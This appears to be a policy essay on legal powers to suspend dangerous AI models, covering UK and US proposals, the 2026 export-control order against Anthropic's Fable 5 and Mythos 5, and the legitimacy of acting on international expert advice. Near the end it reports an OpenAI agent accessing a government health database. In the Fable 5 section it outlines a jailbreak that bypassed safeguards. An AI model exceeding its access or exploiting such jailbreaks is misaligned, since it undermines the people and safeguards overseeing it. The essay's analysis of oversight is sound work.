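In Britain, the argument has centred on the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services. In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would have let the Secretary of State shut down data centres or AI systems posing a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the amendment, including former Conservative science minister George Freeman, but the government did not.

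Sobel's amendment concentrated on data centres, whose operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. The government would have given them as much notice as possible, and they could have challenged a decision in the High Court. After an incident, they would have had to reduce the danger and set up monitoring before resuming work.

Unlike an order to a developer, this approach could stop a model whose developer was abroad or refused to cooperate. But it could also do more accidental damage, because a data centre may run hospital records and payment systems alongside an AI model. Ministers would need to know whether the operator could cut off one customer's service without affecting the others.

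Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, took up the idea in the House of Lords in September. He wanted a power of last resort for use if an AI model caused a serious crisis, and argued that the government had no clear legal authority to order a shutdown. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that some in industry responded that British companies also needed to rely less on foreign technology.

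The government rejected the proposal within days. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad reported in Arabic that a spokesman said companies were responsible for making their products safe. He said the government would continue to study the risks through its AI Security Institute, and that the bill would strengthen the country's defences, including those of data centres.

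Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports, however, that the government tabled an amendment on AI to the same bill on 19 October. The amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents occur and prevent them from happening again. Consultation with industry and secondary legislation would follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) is much more critical of what seems to be the same clause. She writes that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

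Powers to inspect and test AI models could make an advance authorisation work better by letting ministers check an international body's warning against British evidence, although they do not include the power to suspend a model. Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. With legal powers, the institute might no longer depend on developers' goodwill for access to a model that another country had reported as dangerous.

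Sobel has a separate bill, which was due for its second reading in the Commons on 13 November. Bills from backbench MPs rarely become law without the government's help, so a British shutdown power will probably depend on ministers changing their minds.

| Law or proposal | What must happen first | Who decides | How long a restriction lasts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (EU) | For withdrawal, the Commission must consider it necessary and appropriate | European Commission | No fixed limit | In force |
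| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | A covered incident outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | No fixed limit | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | A preliminary determination or finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | In committee, with a rewrite under way |
| Sanders–Casar bill (US) | Nothing, because the ban and pause apply from the start | Congress, then a new department | Permanent for superintelligence | Not passed |
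| Sobel's amendment (UK) | A catastrophic risk to lives, services or security | Secretary of State | Until the operator has reduced the danger and set up monitoring | Without government support |

### Can a national order stop a model used worldwide?

The British government is right that a British order would have limited reach. If ministers blocked British users from an American model, Britain would lose the model's benefits but still face much of the risk. The developer could go on training the model and selling it elsewhere, and a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital.

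The objection is weaker when the dangerous system runs in Britain. Andrea Miotti, whose group Control AI backed Sobel's amendment, gave the examples of attackers using a British data centre and a company developing superintelligent AI on British soil. In either case, a British order could stop the activity directly. The company might move its work to another country, but moving a large training run takes time, and the delay could be valuable.

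Supporters of an international system reply more broadly that the government's objection counts against acting alone, but not against having the power to act with others. If an AI body recommended that its members suspend a model, and the United States, the EU and Britain all made orders on the same day, the company could not simply carry on in two of those markets while suspended in the third. Other members could also stop it from renting computing power in their territory.

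Governments can coordinate in this way only if each already has the necessary law. If ministers in every country refused to legislate because the others might not act, no government would be ready to carry out a recommendation. The British government fears issuing a pointless order alone. A British statute could prevent this by allowing a suspension only when the developer's home country, or a certain number of other members, had also agreed to act, but one reluctant government could then delay the rest.

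The developer's home country would usually matter most. Many advanced models run on computers that the developer controls, so an American order to an American company could end the service everywhere. A narrower order can have the same effect. In June, export controls that applied only to foreigners led Anthropic to suspend its models for all users, because it could not check their nationality. In such a case a British order would add little, but it would be more useful if the company had licensed the model to a British cloud provider or if the American government had decided not to act.

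Coordinated orders would also work poorly for a model whose weights anyone can download. Governments could require cloud companies to stop running it, which would make large-scale use harder. But they could not recall copies already on private computers, and a country outside the agreement could keep hosting the model. An order would therefore need to come before the developer released the weights. The FRONTIER Act would allow such an order because it covers development and internal use, whereas the Kill Switch Act would generally allow one only after an incident outside testing.

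## Do standing powers make governments faster, and what errors follow?

A standing power is one already in law when a danger appears. It saves a government the time needed to pass a statute, but in most of the cases below, that time would have been a small part of the delay. Governments that already had the power to act took between one day and nine months to use it. Some also acted quickly on weak evidence or restricted more than they intended, and then took much longer to reverse the order than to make it.

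### Sanctions under the same law

American presidents have used the same power, section 5 of the UN Participation Act, to carry out UN sanctions at different speeds. The Security Council ordered sanctions against Southern Rhodesia on 16 December 1966, and President Johnson signed the order carrying them out 20 days later. When the Council widened the sanctions in May 1968, he took 61 days. President Clinton took nine days to carry out the Rwandan arms embargo of 1994. Since the legal authority was the same, the differences probably came from how urgent the president thought each order was and how long officials needed to draft it. An arms embargo is simpler to write than a ban on nearly all trade.

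Automatic effect removes this delay. British ministers used the 2018 sanctions Act to make regulations that apply a UN asset freeze to each newly listed person without a further British decision. The time saved is easiest to measure for the Financial Action Task Force's lists, where delays had reached 284 days in 2023 before automatic effect ended them.

An official with a simple task can be nearly as fast. Two days after the UN listed Yassin Kadi, the European Commission froze his assets by adding his name to an annex. The UN took about 11 years to remove him from its list.

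### The lost month of February 2020

The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. It declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when it knew of 98 cases outside China. Its emergency committee had met a week earlier but could not agree on whether to declare one.

Many governments already had strong health powers. On 10 February, British ministers made regulations that let officials in England detain and isolate people who might be infected. They did not order a lockdown until 26 March, 56 days after the WHO's declaration. They used the same 1984 Act for both, and the Court of Appeal later confirmed that it authorised the lockdown, so ministers had the legal power to order one throughout those 56 days.

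Some of this delay is understandable, because the WHO did not recommend lockdowns in January. It advised countries to prepare to find cases, isolate them and trace their contacts. But the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up at the request of the WHO's member states, concluded in 2021 that February 2020 was a lost month because too many governments had waited to see what would happen. According to modelling cited by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2025, a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

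Two other governments used standing powers much faster. South Korea had created an emergency procedure for approving medical tests after a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus. It approved its first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020, five days after the WHO's declaration. This is good evidence for advance authorisation, although South Korea also had laboratories ready to use the tests and officials who remembered the earlier outbreak.

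President Trump acted even sooner, using a standing immigration power on 31 January to bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. The WHO's committee had advised against travel restrictions the day before. He did not restrict travel from continental Europe until March, and genetic studies later traced most of New York's early cases to Europe. The power let him act within a day, but at first he used it on only one of the routes by which the virus was arriving.

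### How fast can a legislature act without a standing power?

The Coronavirus Act became law six days after ministers introduced it. Parliament acted faster in 2025 to give ministers power over a single company, British Steel. On 27 March, the Chinese-owned company announced plans that could have closed Britain's last two working blast furnaces. After talks with the owner failed, the government recalled MPs from their Easter break. On Saturday 12 April, both Houses passed an Act that let ministers direct the company to keep the furnaces running, and it became law that day.

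An AI emergency could be much like this, involving one company and one decision, with little time to make it. One drawback of the speed was that the Act had no expiry date, although MPs had asked for one.

Preparing an emergency law can take far longer than passing it through Parliament. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the European rules on storing telephone and internet records on 8 April 2014. British ministers introduced a replacement bill 97 days later, on 14 July, and it became law three days after that. A year later the High Court found part of the Act unlawful.

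Congress usually takes longer. It passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Comparing only laws that passed also makes emergency legislation look faster than it is. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, was still in committee in early December 2026, more than four months after its sponsors introduced it.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

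In June 2026 the US government used a standing power to restrict Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

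Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

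Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take both models down and mentioned a national security threat without describing it. Senior officials later called the export controls a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

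Anthropic received the legal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

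Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The government had issued the legal order about a day after Jassy's warning, and the company carried it out within five hours.

The order applied only to foreigners because export law deals with foreign access, but American users lost the models too. The order could also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that restricting employees' access could exclude some of the researchers needed to correct the problem. Two weeks passed before Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, and then only for Mythos 5.

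### An old power for a new purpose

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. The Commerce Department had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

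The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not identify any military intelligence use.

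It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

Lawyers disagreed about how serious the problem was. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled information about cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical, arguing that it is a stretch to say the company has released the technology when a user sees the model's answers but never its weights or source code. The government might reply that a foreign company could ask the model huge numbers of questions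 and train a rival on the answers. But the export rules exclude the machine-readable form of a program from the relevant definition, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The sceptics have the better argument about users. The export rules apply more easily to foreign employees' access to weights, but a control limited to those employees would have left the models available to the public. The government got its result quickly partly because Anthropic complied with the order before arguing against it. A company that thought the order invalid might have kept its model running and gone to court.

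### What was the evidence?

Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". But Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

Anthropic later tested the claim on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings.

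Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, and it chose the expert who saw the report. In a separate warning on 9 June, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had built a jailbreak within a few hours and then extended it to some multi-step attacks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It is unclear whether the warning influenced the US government.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing institute. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

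On the public evidence, the government had good reason to investigate but not to cut off users worldwide. It might have had stronger secret evidence, but nobody outside could check. Kessler also said that no other department had conducted a review and that none was necessary. Four House members, including the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, had already asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

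The government's quarrel with Anthropic made these omissions more serious. The Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. An independent finding would have helped the government show that it was responding to a danger rather than punishing a critic.

### How the restriction ended

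The letter did not set an expiry date or say what Anthropic had to do to have the restriction lifted. The House members asked for the criteria by 26 June. On that day Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

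The first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026; Mayer Brown). It argued, partly based on the major questions doctrine, that the order exceeded the government's powers. Congress has exempted export control decisions from much of the ordinary judicial review of agencies. Moloney (2025) describes limited review and a lack of transparency in a related part of the export control system, the list of restricted foreign companies.

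Negotiation restored access before litigation could. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and more joint research.

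On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days, and the company restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The company spent some of those 18 days building and testing the new safeguard. But if other models could already do what Amazon had reported, customers lost the service while the company fixed a problem that had added little danger. Legion told the court that the loss threatened its survival (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

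The order also influenced companies that had not received one. On 26 June another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release. A standing power can thus give a government influence without a formal order that a court or legislature could examine.

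### When national institutions weaken an order

A government can issue an order on time and still fail to enforce it. China would be one of the two most important members of any treaty on advanced AI. Its regulators work under the direction of the Communist Party, whereas many proposals assume that each member will have an independent regulator. Chinese regulators also often enforce rules in campaigns, strictly in one period and loosely in the next. They would find it hard to enforce an order to stop a company that national leaders regard as strategically important.

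Local officials in China have reason to protect important employers, because they are more likely to win promotion if their region attracts investment and grows. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, switched off monitors and delayed enforcement. Their conduct improved only after Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials in a province with a leading AI laboratory might similarly warn the laboratory before an inspection or accept a false report of how much computing power it had used.

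An international body can reduce these problems without requiring China to create an independent regulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese civil nuclear sites alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. Inspecting AI development would be harder, since a company could split a training run between sites or use smuggled chips. But it is more realistic to ask China for outside access and technical competence than for political independence.

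Regulators outside China also face political pressure. Rasser notes that the US commerce secretary, who signed the order against Anthropic, can dismiss the head of CAISI at will.

### Which delays can a law remove?

| Case | Did the executive already have the power? | Days from warning to order or Act | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, 1966–67 | Yes | 20 | Drafting and the president's decision |
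| Wider US sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, 1968 | Yes | 61 | Drafting and the president's decision |
| US arms embargo on Rwanda, 1994 | Yes | 9 | Drafting and the president's decision |
| British checks on Nigeria and South Africa, 2023 | Yes | 284 | A separate British order, with slow cost estimates |
| US entry ban on travellers from China, 2020 | Yes | 1 | Little delay |
| England's first lockdown, 2020 | Yes | 56 | Ministers' decision |
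| British data retention law, 2014 | No | 100 | Preparing the bill, which Parliament passed in three days |
| British Steel, 2025 | No | 16 | Talks with the owner before a one-day Act |
| US order to Anthropic, 2026 | Disputed | 1 | Talks with the company |

Advance authorisation saves the time a legislature takes to pass a bill. In Britain this can be as little as a day if the government has a majority and a text ready. Drafting takes longer, and a standing power saves that time too. The benefit is larger in the United States, where a bill may take months or never pass. If recommendations take effect automatically, governments also avoid the wait for a signature, but in most of these cases officials could have signed much sooner if they had wanted to.

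Detection takes time regardless of the statute. In 2020 the WHO needed 30 days to get from the first reports to a declaration. An AI testing institute may be able to check a specific claim much faster than it can assess a whole model, and Rasser thinks 72 hours would be enough if the institute had tested the model before release. He also notes that CAISI has only about 30 staff. A law can give an institute money and access to models in advance, but officials who skip the test to save time risk repeating the mistakes of June.

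Political hesitation is harder to remove. A law can require a minister to respond to a recommendation by a deadline and explain any refusal. This might have exposed the inaction of February 2020 sooner, but it would not have made ministers choose the right measures. A law that made recommended measures compulsory would prevent hesitation, but it would also enforce mistaken recommendations.

Companies may be unable to carry out a targeted order unless they prepare before an emergency. Anthropic was able to switch off its models within hours, but not for foreigners alone. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* says that gaps in identity checks turned a targeted order into a general shutdown. A law could require companies to build and test several kinds of restriction, such as blocking one dangerous function or one group of users. But checking every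 user's nationality would mean collecting sensitive personal data from hundreds of millions of people for an order that might never come. Blocking a dangerous function for everyone would avoid that data collection and would have suited the concern about Fable 5 better.

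## Is it legitimate to act on the advice of a body that no electorate chose?

A government can legitimately act on an unelected body's advice if ministers can realistically reject it and independent people can check the evidence. Voters in most democracies do not choose central bankers or chief medical officers, and ministers routinely rely on them. Relying on an international AI body is harder to defend because no single legislature could abolish it and some of its most important evidence would be secret.

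Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish an institution's right to rule from a widespread belief that it has that right. If an institution has the right to rule, people have a reason to comply with a rule even if they have not judged it to be good. A body that only makes recommendations claims less authority, since ministers may reject them. But if a statute gives its recommendations automatic effect, the body is in practice ruling, and a company must obey even if nobody in its own country has judged the recommendation sound.

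### Consent given in advance

The democratic case for advance authorisation depends on the legislature that passes the law, and has four premises:

- Legislators can deliberate more calmly before a crisis than during one.
- By passing the law, they consent to a defined set of measures.
- They can repeal the law if they change their minds.
- They can judge afterwards how ministers used the power, and voters can judge them all at the next election.

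If these conditions are met, a minister who suspends a model acts with the legislature's authority, and the AI body has only supplied a reason for using that authority.

Legislators have more time before a crisis, but they may not use it. A Commons committee spent 19 minutes on the regulations that gave the Financial Action Task Force's lists automatic effect. AI companies would probably follow a bill on emergency powers closely, while most voters would not.

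Legislators agree to a text, but other people later decide what it covers, which makes the legislators' consent less secure than it looks. The MPs who debated the United Nations Act in 1946 did not foresee that ministers would use it against British citizens. An article from the Cato Institute accuses the Trump administration of using powers meant for invasion, war and grave security threats to deal with ordinary political problems.

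Gaps in a statute can be as important as its wording. Dyzenhaus's *The Constitution of Law* describes a South African law of 1963 that let police detain people for interrogation for up to 90 days but did not cover the conditions of detention. One detainee, Albie Sachs, wanted books and writing materials. Two judges thought that denying him reading matter would amount to punishment, which Parliament could not have intended for someone who had not been convicted. The appeal court overruled them because it thought the law's purpose was to put psychological pressure on detainees to talk. An AI order would be far milder, but judges might fill gaps in the statute behind it in the same way. For example, if the statute did not specify whether hospitals could keep using a suspended model, a court might defer to whatever the minister thought the emergency required.

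Even a well-drafted law connects voters only loosely to the final decision. Buchanan and Keohane note that much of what officials do in a modern state never comes to a democratic vote. As the chain of delegation from voters to officials gets longer, voters eventually have influence in name only. An AI body would lengthen the chain by adding the governments that appoint its members and the technicians who run its tests.

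In Britain, a simple majority in Parliament can repeal the law, but in the United States, Congress would usually need two-thirds of each chamber to override a president who wanted to keep the power. Weitzman (2021) argues that emergency powers belong to Congress, which may choose whether to lend them to the president, and that the change Congress made after *Chadha* undermined the National Emergencies Act. If Weitzman is right, Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to take back its own powers from a president who objects.

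Repeal can also be legally easy but too expensive in practice. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak democratic state really consents to an institution such as the World Trade Organization, because staying out would cost it so much. If governments made market access conditional on accepting AI rules, as President Macron has proposed, a small country might keep a law that most of its legislators wanted to repeal. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties that create such institutions. Each renewal would give a country a real chance to leave, but would make its partners less sure that it would stay.

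The premise about judging ministers afterwards is the weakest. For Buchanan and Keohane, accountability requires a standard of conduct, information about whether officials met it, and a way to penalise them if they did not. When the evidence is secret, outsiders lack that information. After the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, nobody outside the government could tell whether it had better evidence than it had made public. Posner claims in *Executive Decision* that the only remedies for presidential abuse are political, through impeachment or elections. But both work badly if legislators and voters cannot find out what happened, and few people would change their vote over one suspended model.

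### When ministers and the body blame each other

If a suspension turns out to be a mistake, the minister can point to the experts who recommended it, and they can reply that they only gave advice. British ministers could similarly cite the UN sanctions list as the reason for freezing Mohammed al-Ghabra's assets, although Britain itself had asked the UN to list him. A government could also press an AI body to recommend a measure that the government already wanted, and then present the recommendation as independent advice.

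*The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) describes an "accountability deficit" in international regulation. International bodies increasingly do the work of government departments, but national governments and courts do not directly control them. The paper identifies two responses. States can try to extend their own administrative law to international decisions, and international bodies can adopt procedures such as giving reasons, letting affected people take part and reviewing past decisions.

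An AI body would need both national and international checks. A British court could ask a minister to justify an order, but it could not make an international body hand over its test results. The body could have a duty to give reasons and correct its errors, but it could not punish a minister who had followed a recommendation without reading it.

Ministers find it harder to shift the blame when they have discretion, because they could have refused. When recommendations take effect automatically, ministers have not approved anything, and the international body can point out that each legislature chose to attach consequences to the body's findings. The legislators who voted for the law may have left office years ago.

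But most ministers who are free to refuse a recommendation will prefer to follow it, because they can share the blame for a mistaken recommendation with the experts, but will take almost all of it themselves if they refuse and the model then causes harm. Ministers with no staff who can check the tests are especially likely to follow. A legal duty to publish their own assessment would make it harder for ministers to approve recommendations without thinking, provided they could pay people to write a proper assessment.

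### Should courts trust the government in an emergency?

Legal scholars have long disagreed about how far law can control a government in an emergency. Bradley (2013), in *Emergency Power and Two-Tiered Legality*, sorts their views on the American presidency into three groups. Some want the normal law to apply unchanged, some want courts to interpret it more generously for the president, and some think the president may have to act outside it.

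*The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) defends wide discretion for the executive. It argues that scholars worry a great deal about voters trusting a bad leader and very little about voters failing to trust a good one. The executive has more expertise than a legislature and can act faster and more secretly. If a leader would use a power well, limits on it are "all cost and no benefit". Posner and Vermeule have argued elsewhere that judges should defer to the government during an emergency if its position has any rational basis.

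A bad leader can give the same speeches as a good one, so a good leader needs to do something that a bad leader would be less willing to do. One of Posner and Vermeule's examples is President Roosevelt, who put two prominent Republicans in charge of the War Department and the Navy. The appointees would see inside information and could alert the public if his strategy departed too far from the national interest. Leaders can also give up some control by setting up independent commissions, making their decisions more openly, or committing themselves to acting with other countries.

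A president who waits for an AI body's recommendation would send this kind of signal, though it would be worthless if the government controlled the body. The US government could not send one when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. People who favour strong executives therefore have a reason to welcome outside advice, though not to be bound by it.

Dyzenhaus defends legal control of the executive, and distinguishes rule by law, which only requires a statute that permits what the government does, from the rule of law, which also requires the government to respect legal principles that judges can enforce. In a "legal black hole", the executive acts without any legal constraint, while in a "grey hole" constraints exist but are too weak to stop it doing as it pleases. Dyzenhaus thinks grey holes may be more dangerous, because they make uncontrolled power look lawful.

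His examples include *Liversidge v Anderson*, decided in Britain in 1941. A wartime regulation let a minister detain anyone he had "reasonable cause" to believe had hostile origins or associations. The judges, with only Lord Atkin dissenting, held that the minister's own word was enough, so the courts could not test his reasons. An AI statute that let a minister act on "reasonable grounds" could likewise fail to constrain him if judges treated the existence of a recommendation as sufficient grounds.

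Vermeule (2009), in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, thinks that such holes are inevitable and impracticable to eliminate. His title refers to Carl Schmitt, the fascist legal theorist who argued that law cannot govern a state of emergency. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, a response to Vermeule, summarises his claim that American courts relax flexible standards such as "reasonableness" and "good cause" during national crises.

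The two sides agree on some points. In *Legality's Affirmation* (2017), Dyzenhaus praised Vermeule's account of how the administrative state grew out of the American constitution's own legal logic. But in *Schmitten in the USA* (2020), he accused Vermeule of going even further than Schmitt in some respects.

Dyzenhaus also accepts that governments need to act in emergencies, but wants them to do so under statutes that let judges supervise officials. He rejects a proposal by Oren Gross, another legal scholar, that officials should break the law openly when they must and then ask the public to approve. He argues that officials would soon learn to expect forgiveness. Gross's approach would work especially badly for AI because a company with good lawyers could ignore an order that had no legal force.

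Posner and Vermeule are more persuasive about the first few days of an AI emergency. A judge cannot easily evaluate a test of a model's abilities overnight, and the state can compensate a company for a mistaken suspension more fully than it can compensate someone for months in detention. Dyzenhaus is more persuasive about the period after that, when experts can repeat the test and give a court evidence to examine. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company facing a provisional order would usually get only a departmental hearing. Whether that hearing would be a grey hole depends on how willing officials were to overrule their own Secretary.

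### Whose advice would it be?

An institution can be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has traditionally answered to its biggest donors. They also cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund enforced its lending conditions less strictly for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI body might be similarly lenient towards American and Chinese companies.

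José Bustani, Director-General of the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban, lost his post after confrontations with the United States about inspections. According to Kingsbury and colleagues, an international tribunal upheld parts of his complaint in 2003. The head of an AI body might hesitate to criticise an American model for fear of being removed in the same way.

Governments could reduce this dominance by denying the two countries a veto, but then one or both would probably stay out. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). A more modest remedy would protect the body's head and technical staff from dismissal over an unwelcome finding, but it would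 also make it harder for governments to remove anyone biased or incompetent.

Smaller states face the same dangers but have less influence. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Under the draft treaty with a two-member Executive Council, Australia would have no vote on how to respond to such an incident. Enough governments are interested in AI to fill a larger council. The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at that month's General Assembly debate, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

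Reserving council seats for each region would help, but a larger council would take longer to agree. Letting any affected state submit evidence and receive a reasoned answer would delay decisions less, but it would mainly benefit states with enough experts to prepare a submission. Read recommends helping members of parliament attend international meetings on AI. That would be cheap and would let them question the experts directly, though it would not give their countries a vote.

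Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because many of the people who best understand advanced models work for the companies that build them, or used to. An expert might protect a former employer or try to damage its rival. The usual remedy is for experts to declare their interests and withdraw from affected cases. But there are so few leading developers that nearly every case would concern an industry expert's own company or a competitor. A strict rule would therefore exclude almost everyone from industry, including the people most likely to notice a flawed test. The body could let them explain the evidence but not vote on the recommendation, though they would still have some influence over what the voting members believed.

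Classified evidence is the hardest problem. An intelligence agency may have supplied it, or it may describe an attack that others could copy. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can have exceptions, but warn that voters have no democratic way to respond when unaccountable officials act in secret. They compare outsiders to someone buying a used car from a seller who will not let the buyer bring a mechanic. The buyer reasonably assumes that something is wrong, and governments would similarly discount a recommendation if nobody could inspect the evidence for it.

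Within a country, people with security clearance can examine secret evidence. British courts sometimes use special advocates, lawyers who see secret material and argue on behalf of the excluded person but generally cannot discuss the material with them. A company may therefore be unable to explain an innocent result because it does not know what the result was. Internationally, the United States would be unlikely to show its intelligence to Chinese officials, and China would be just as cautious. A body that included both countries might have nobody whom both trusted to see all the evidence.

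Several national institutes could instead repeat the test and publish only whether they got the same result. This would be the best remedy if developers allowed foreign institutes enough access, but it would take longer. It would not help if the evidence was an intercepted message about what someone planned to do with the model.

### Accountability at home and assurance abroad

Letting ministers refuse a recommendation keeps them answerable at home, but it also makes other governments less sure that everyone will act. An article on interest.co.nz about American trade policy argues that a commitment is not credible if one side can abandon it without notice. A government that expects others to refuse may refuse too, as the British government's objection to a shutdown power suggests.

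Small doubts about whether each government will follow a recommendation can add up to a large doubt about whether all of them will. Suppose ten governments receive a recommendation, and each is 90 percent likely to follow it, independently of the others. The chance that all ten will follow it is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent. If giving recommendations automatic effect raised each government's likelihood to 99 percent, the chance for all ten would be about 90 percent.

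Governments watch one another, so one early refusal could lead to several more, and an early American order could persuade the rest to follow. It also matters which government refuses, since an order from the developer's home country can sometimes be enough by itself. Making the recommendations take effect automatically does not guarantee compliance, because a legislature can repeal the law, a court can block it, and officials can fail to enforce it.

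Supporters of giving the body's recommendations automatic effect can make a democratic argument for it. An AI model can harm people in any country, so if a minister refuses to suspend one in order to protect a local company, much of the risk falls on people abroad who cannot vote against that minister. Buchanan and Keohane defend international institutions partly because they can correct democracies' tendency to disregard outsiders. A legislature that accepts automatic effect gives up some control in return for the same commitment from other countries, and it can regard this bargain as a use of its democratic power.

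Opponents can answer that if recommendations took effect automatically, a mistake would spread to every member state at once, and no voter could remove the people who had made it. If governments could decide for themselves, one sceptical government could keep the model available, and what happened there might show the others that they were wrong. Opponents can also object to the idea of a bargain, because the legislators who made it would commit their successors to expert judgments about products that did not yet exist.

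The opponents have the better case on suspending a company's model, because the losses are large and the evidence is often uncertain. Their case is much weaker against a duty to report training runs, because an error does little harm and a reporting gap in one country could hide a dangerous project from all the others.

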